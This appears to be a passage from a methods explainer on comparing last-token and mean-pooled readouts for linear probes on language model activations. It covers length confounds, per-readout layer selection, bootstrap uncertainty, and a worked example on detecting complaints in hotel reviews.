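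Yao and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce each state to 64 numbers before training the probes. This changed the AUROC of the difference of means by less than 0.01 for both readouts. They don't report the same check for logistic regression. Logistic regression can make better use of low-variance directions, so the reduction may have lowered its AUROC more for one readout than for the other.

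Last-token probes trained on one dataset still had AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other. Yao and colleagues compared the 20% of texts that scored highest with a probe trained on the same dataset and the 20% that scored highest with a probe trained on the other. Often, less than 20% of the texts in at least one group were in both. Two probes can therefore have similar AUROCs but flag mostly different texts.

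Length may be part of what the probes detect. The Reddit paragraphs average 58.5 tokens, but the 1% that score highest on the Reddit direction average 188.8. Yao and colleagues suggest that this direction responds to extended arguments, which are naturally longer, but it could also respond to length itself.

### The winner changes with the topic

Hazenoot and colleagues trained a probe on nearly every layer, then trained a second classifier to combine the probes' scores, using only training data for both. Because they didn't choose a single layer, neither readout could benefit from a layer chosen for the other. The table shows accuracy in percent on 2,000 sentences per topic from company reports and news articles.

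| Model | Environmental: last | Mean | Max | Social: last | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 92.1 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 95.1 | 94.2 | 95.0 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 94.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 91.7 | 92.0 |

Each score has a margin of error of about one point, so the environmental results give little reason to prefer any one readout. On social topics, the readouts rank in the same order in all three models, with the maximum highest and the last token lowest. However, all three models were run on the same sentences, so these results are not fully independent.

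Details unrelated to the readout changed accuracy by similar amounts. Hazenoot and colleagues tried seven instructions around the sentences on governance, the third topic. Accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points with the last token and by 0.6 to 2.4 points with the mean. A separate implementation of one last-token probe, with the same instruction, training sentences and test sentences, differed from the original by 1.8 points.

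The mean had a clearer advantage in measuring how much of a text is about a topic. The researchers built ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences on the topic, and compared the number of on-topic sentences with the probe's score. The rank correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 with the mean, and 0.61 to 0.89 with the readout that had classified single sentences best, usually the last token or the maximum. The mean's advantage is expected, since each additional sentence on the topic raises the average by a similar amount. The best readout can therefore depend on whether the goal is to detect a topic or to measure its share of the text.

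### Steps for a fair comparison

The problems in these studies suggest the following procedure:

1. Specify the tokens. Name the exact token for the last-token readout and list the positions that the average includes. Print the selected tokens for a few texts, which also reveals padding errors. If texts must be shortened, cut them at the end of a sentence.
2. Match the two classes for length and source. To check this, use the number of tokens as the score. If length alone gives an AUROC well above or below 0.5, a probe may be detecting length.
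3. Keep related texts together. An original and its rewrite belong in the same fold, as do several answers to one question or several passages from one document.
4. Estimate a new direction for each readout. A direction from the last token may not suit averaged states, as Sadeghi and Becker's results with max pooling suggest. Use the same method for both readouts, but tune its settings separately. Then repeat the comparison with a second method, because in Bajwa and Poesio's deception tests the winner depended on it.
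5. Choose the layer separately for each readout, using validation texts that are not part of the final test.
6. Run checks with a known answer. A probe on a shared start token should score 0.5. Randomly reassigned training labels should also give about 0.5 on average. If two readouts are mathematically equal, like the mean and the four-segment mean of a 400-token text, their vectors should match apart from rounding.
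7. Test on new data from a different source, ideally the kind of text on which the probe will be used.
8. Report the uncertainty of the difference. Draw a new sample of texts or pairs many times, with repeats allowed, and calculate both AUROCs on each sample. The middle 95% of the differences gives an interval.

The last step also shows how many texts a comparison needs. With 300 texts per class and an AUROC of 0.9, a single score has a standard error of about 0.013. If the two readouts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.008 and a 95% margin of error of about 0.016. Detecting a gap of 0.006 would take more than 2,000 texts per class.

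### A worked example

Suppose a hotel chain wants to detect complaints in its reviews but only has labelled restaurant reviews. It has 1,000 pairs, each with a review that contains a complaint and a rewrite without it. The chain uses 600 pairs for training, 200 for choosing the layer and 200 for testing, and keeps both texts of a pair in the same set. (These numbers are invented.)

Every review ends with a full stop, which serves as the last token. The average covers all tokens of the review but not the start token. Token count alone separates the complaints from their rewrites with an AUROC of 0.58, because the complaints are longer. After the chain replaces the pairs that differ by more than five tokens, the AUROC falls to 0.51.

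It then trains a separate probe for each readout at three layers and gets these AUROCs on the validation pairs:

| Layer | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 22 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The two readouts tie at 0.93 when each uses its own best layer. Using the mean's best layer for both would make the mean seem to lead by 0.04, while using the last token's best layer for both would put the last token ahead by 0.02.

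On the 200 test pairs, the probe on the last token scores 0.92 and the probe on the mean scores 0.93, a difference well within the margin of error. The probe on the start token scores 0.50, as expected. So far, these results give no reason to prefer either readout.

The chain then labels 300 complaints and 300 other reviews from its own hotels. Without retraining, the last-token readout scores 0.87 and the mean-pooled readout scores 0.91. The difference of 0.04 has a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.06, so the mean is the better choice for these reviews. The last token may do worse because many hotel reviews end with a polite sentence such as "Thank you to the staff." To test this, the chain can remove the closing sentences and score the reviews again. If the last token then scores about as well as the mean, the closing sentences caused the difference.

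Before choosing the mean, the chain should also compare the readouts at the threshold it plans to use, because the readout with the higher AUROC may not do better at that threshold.
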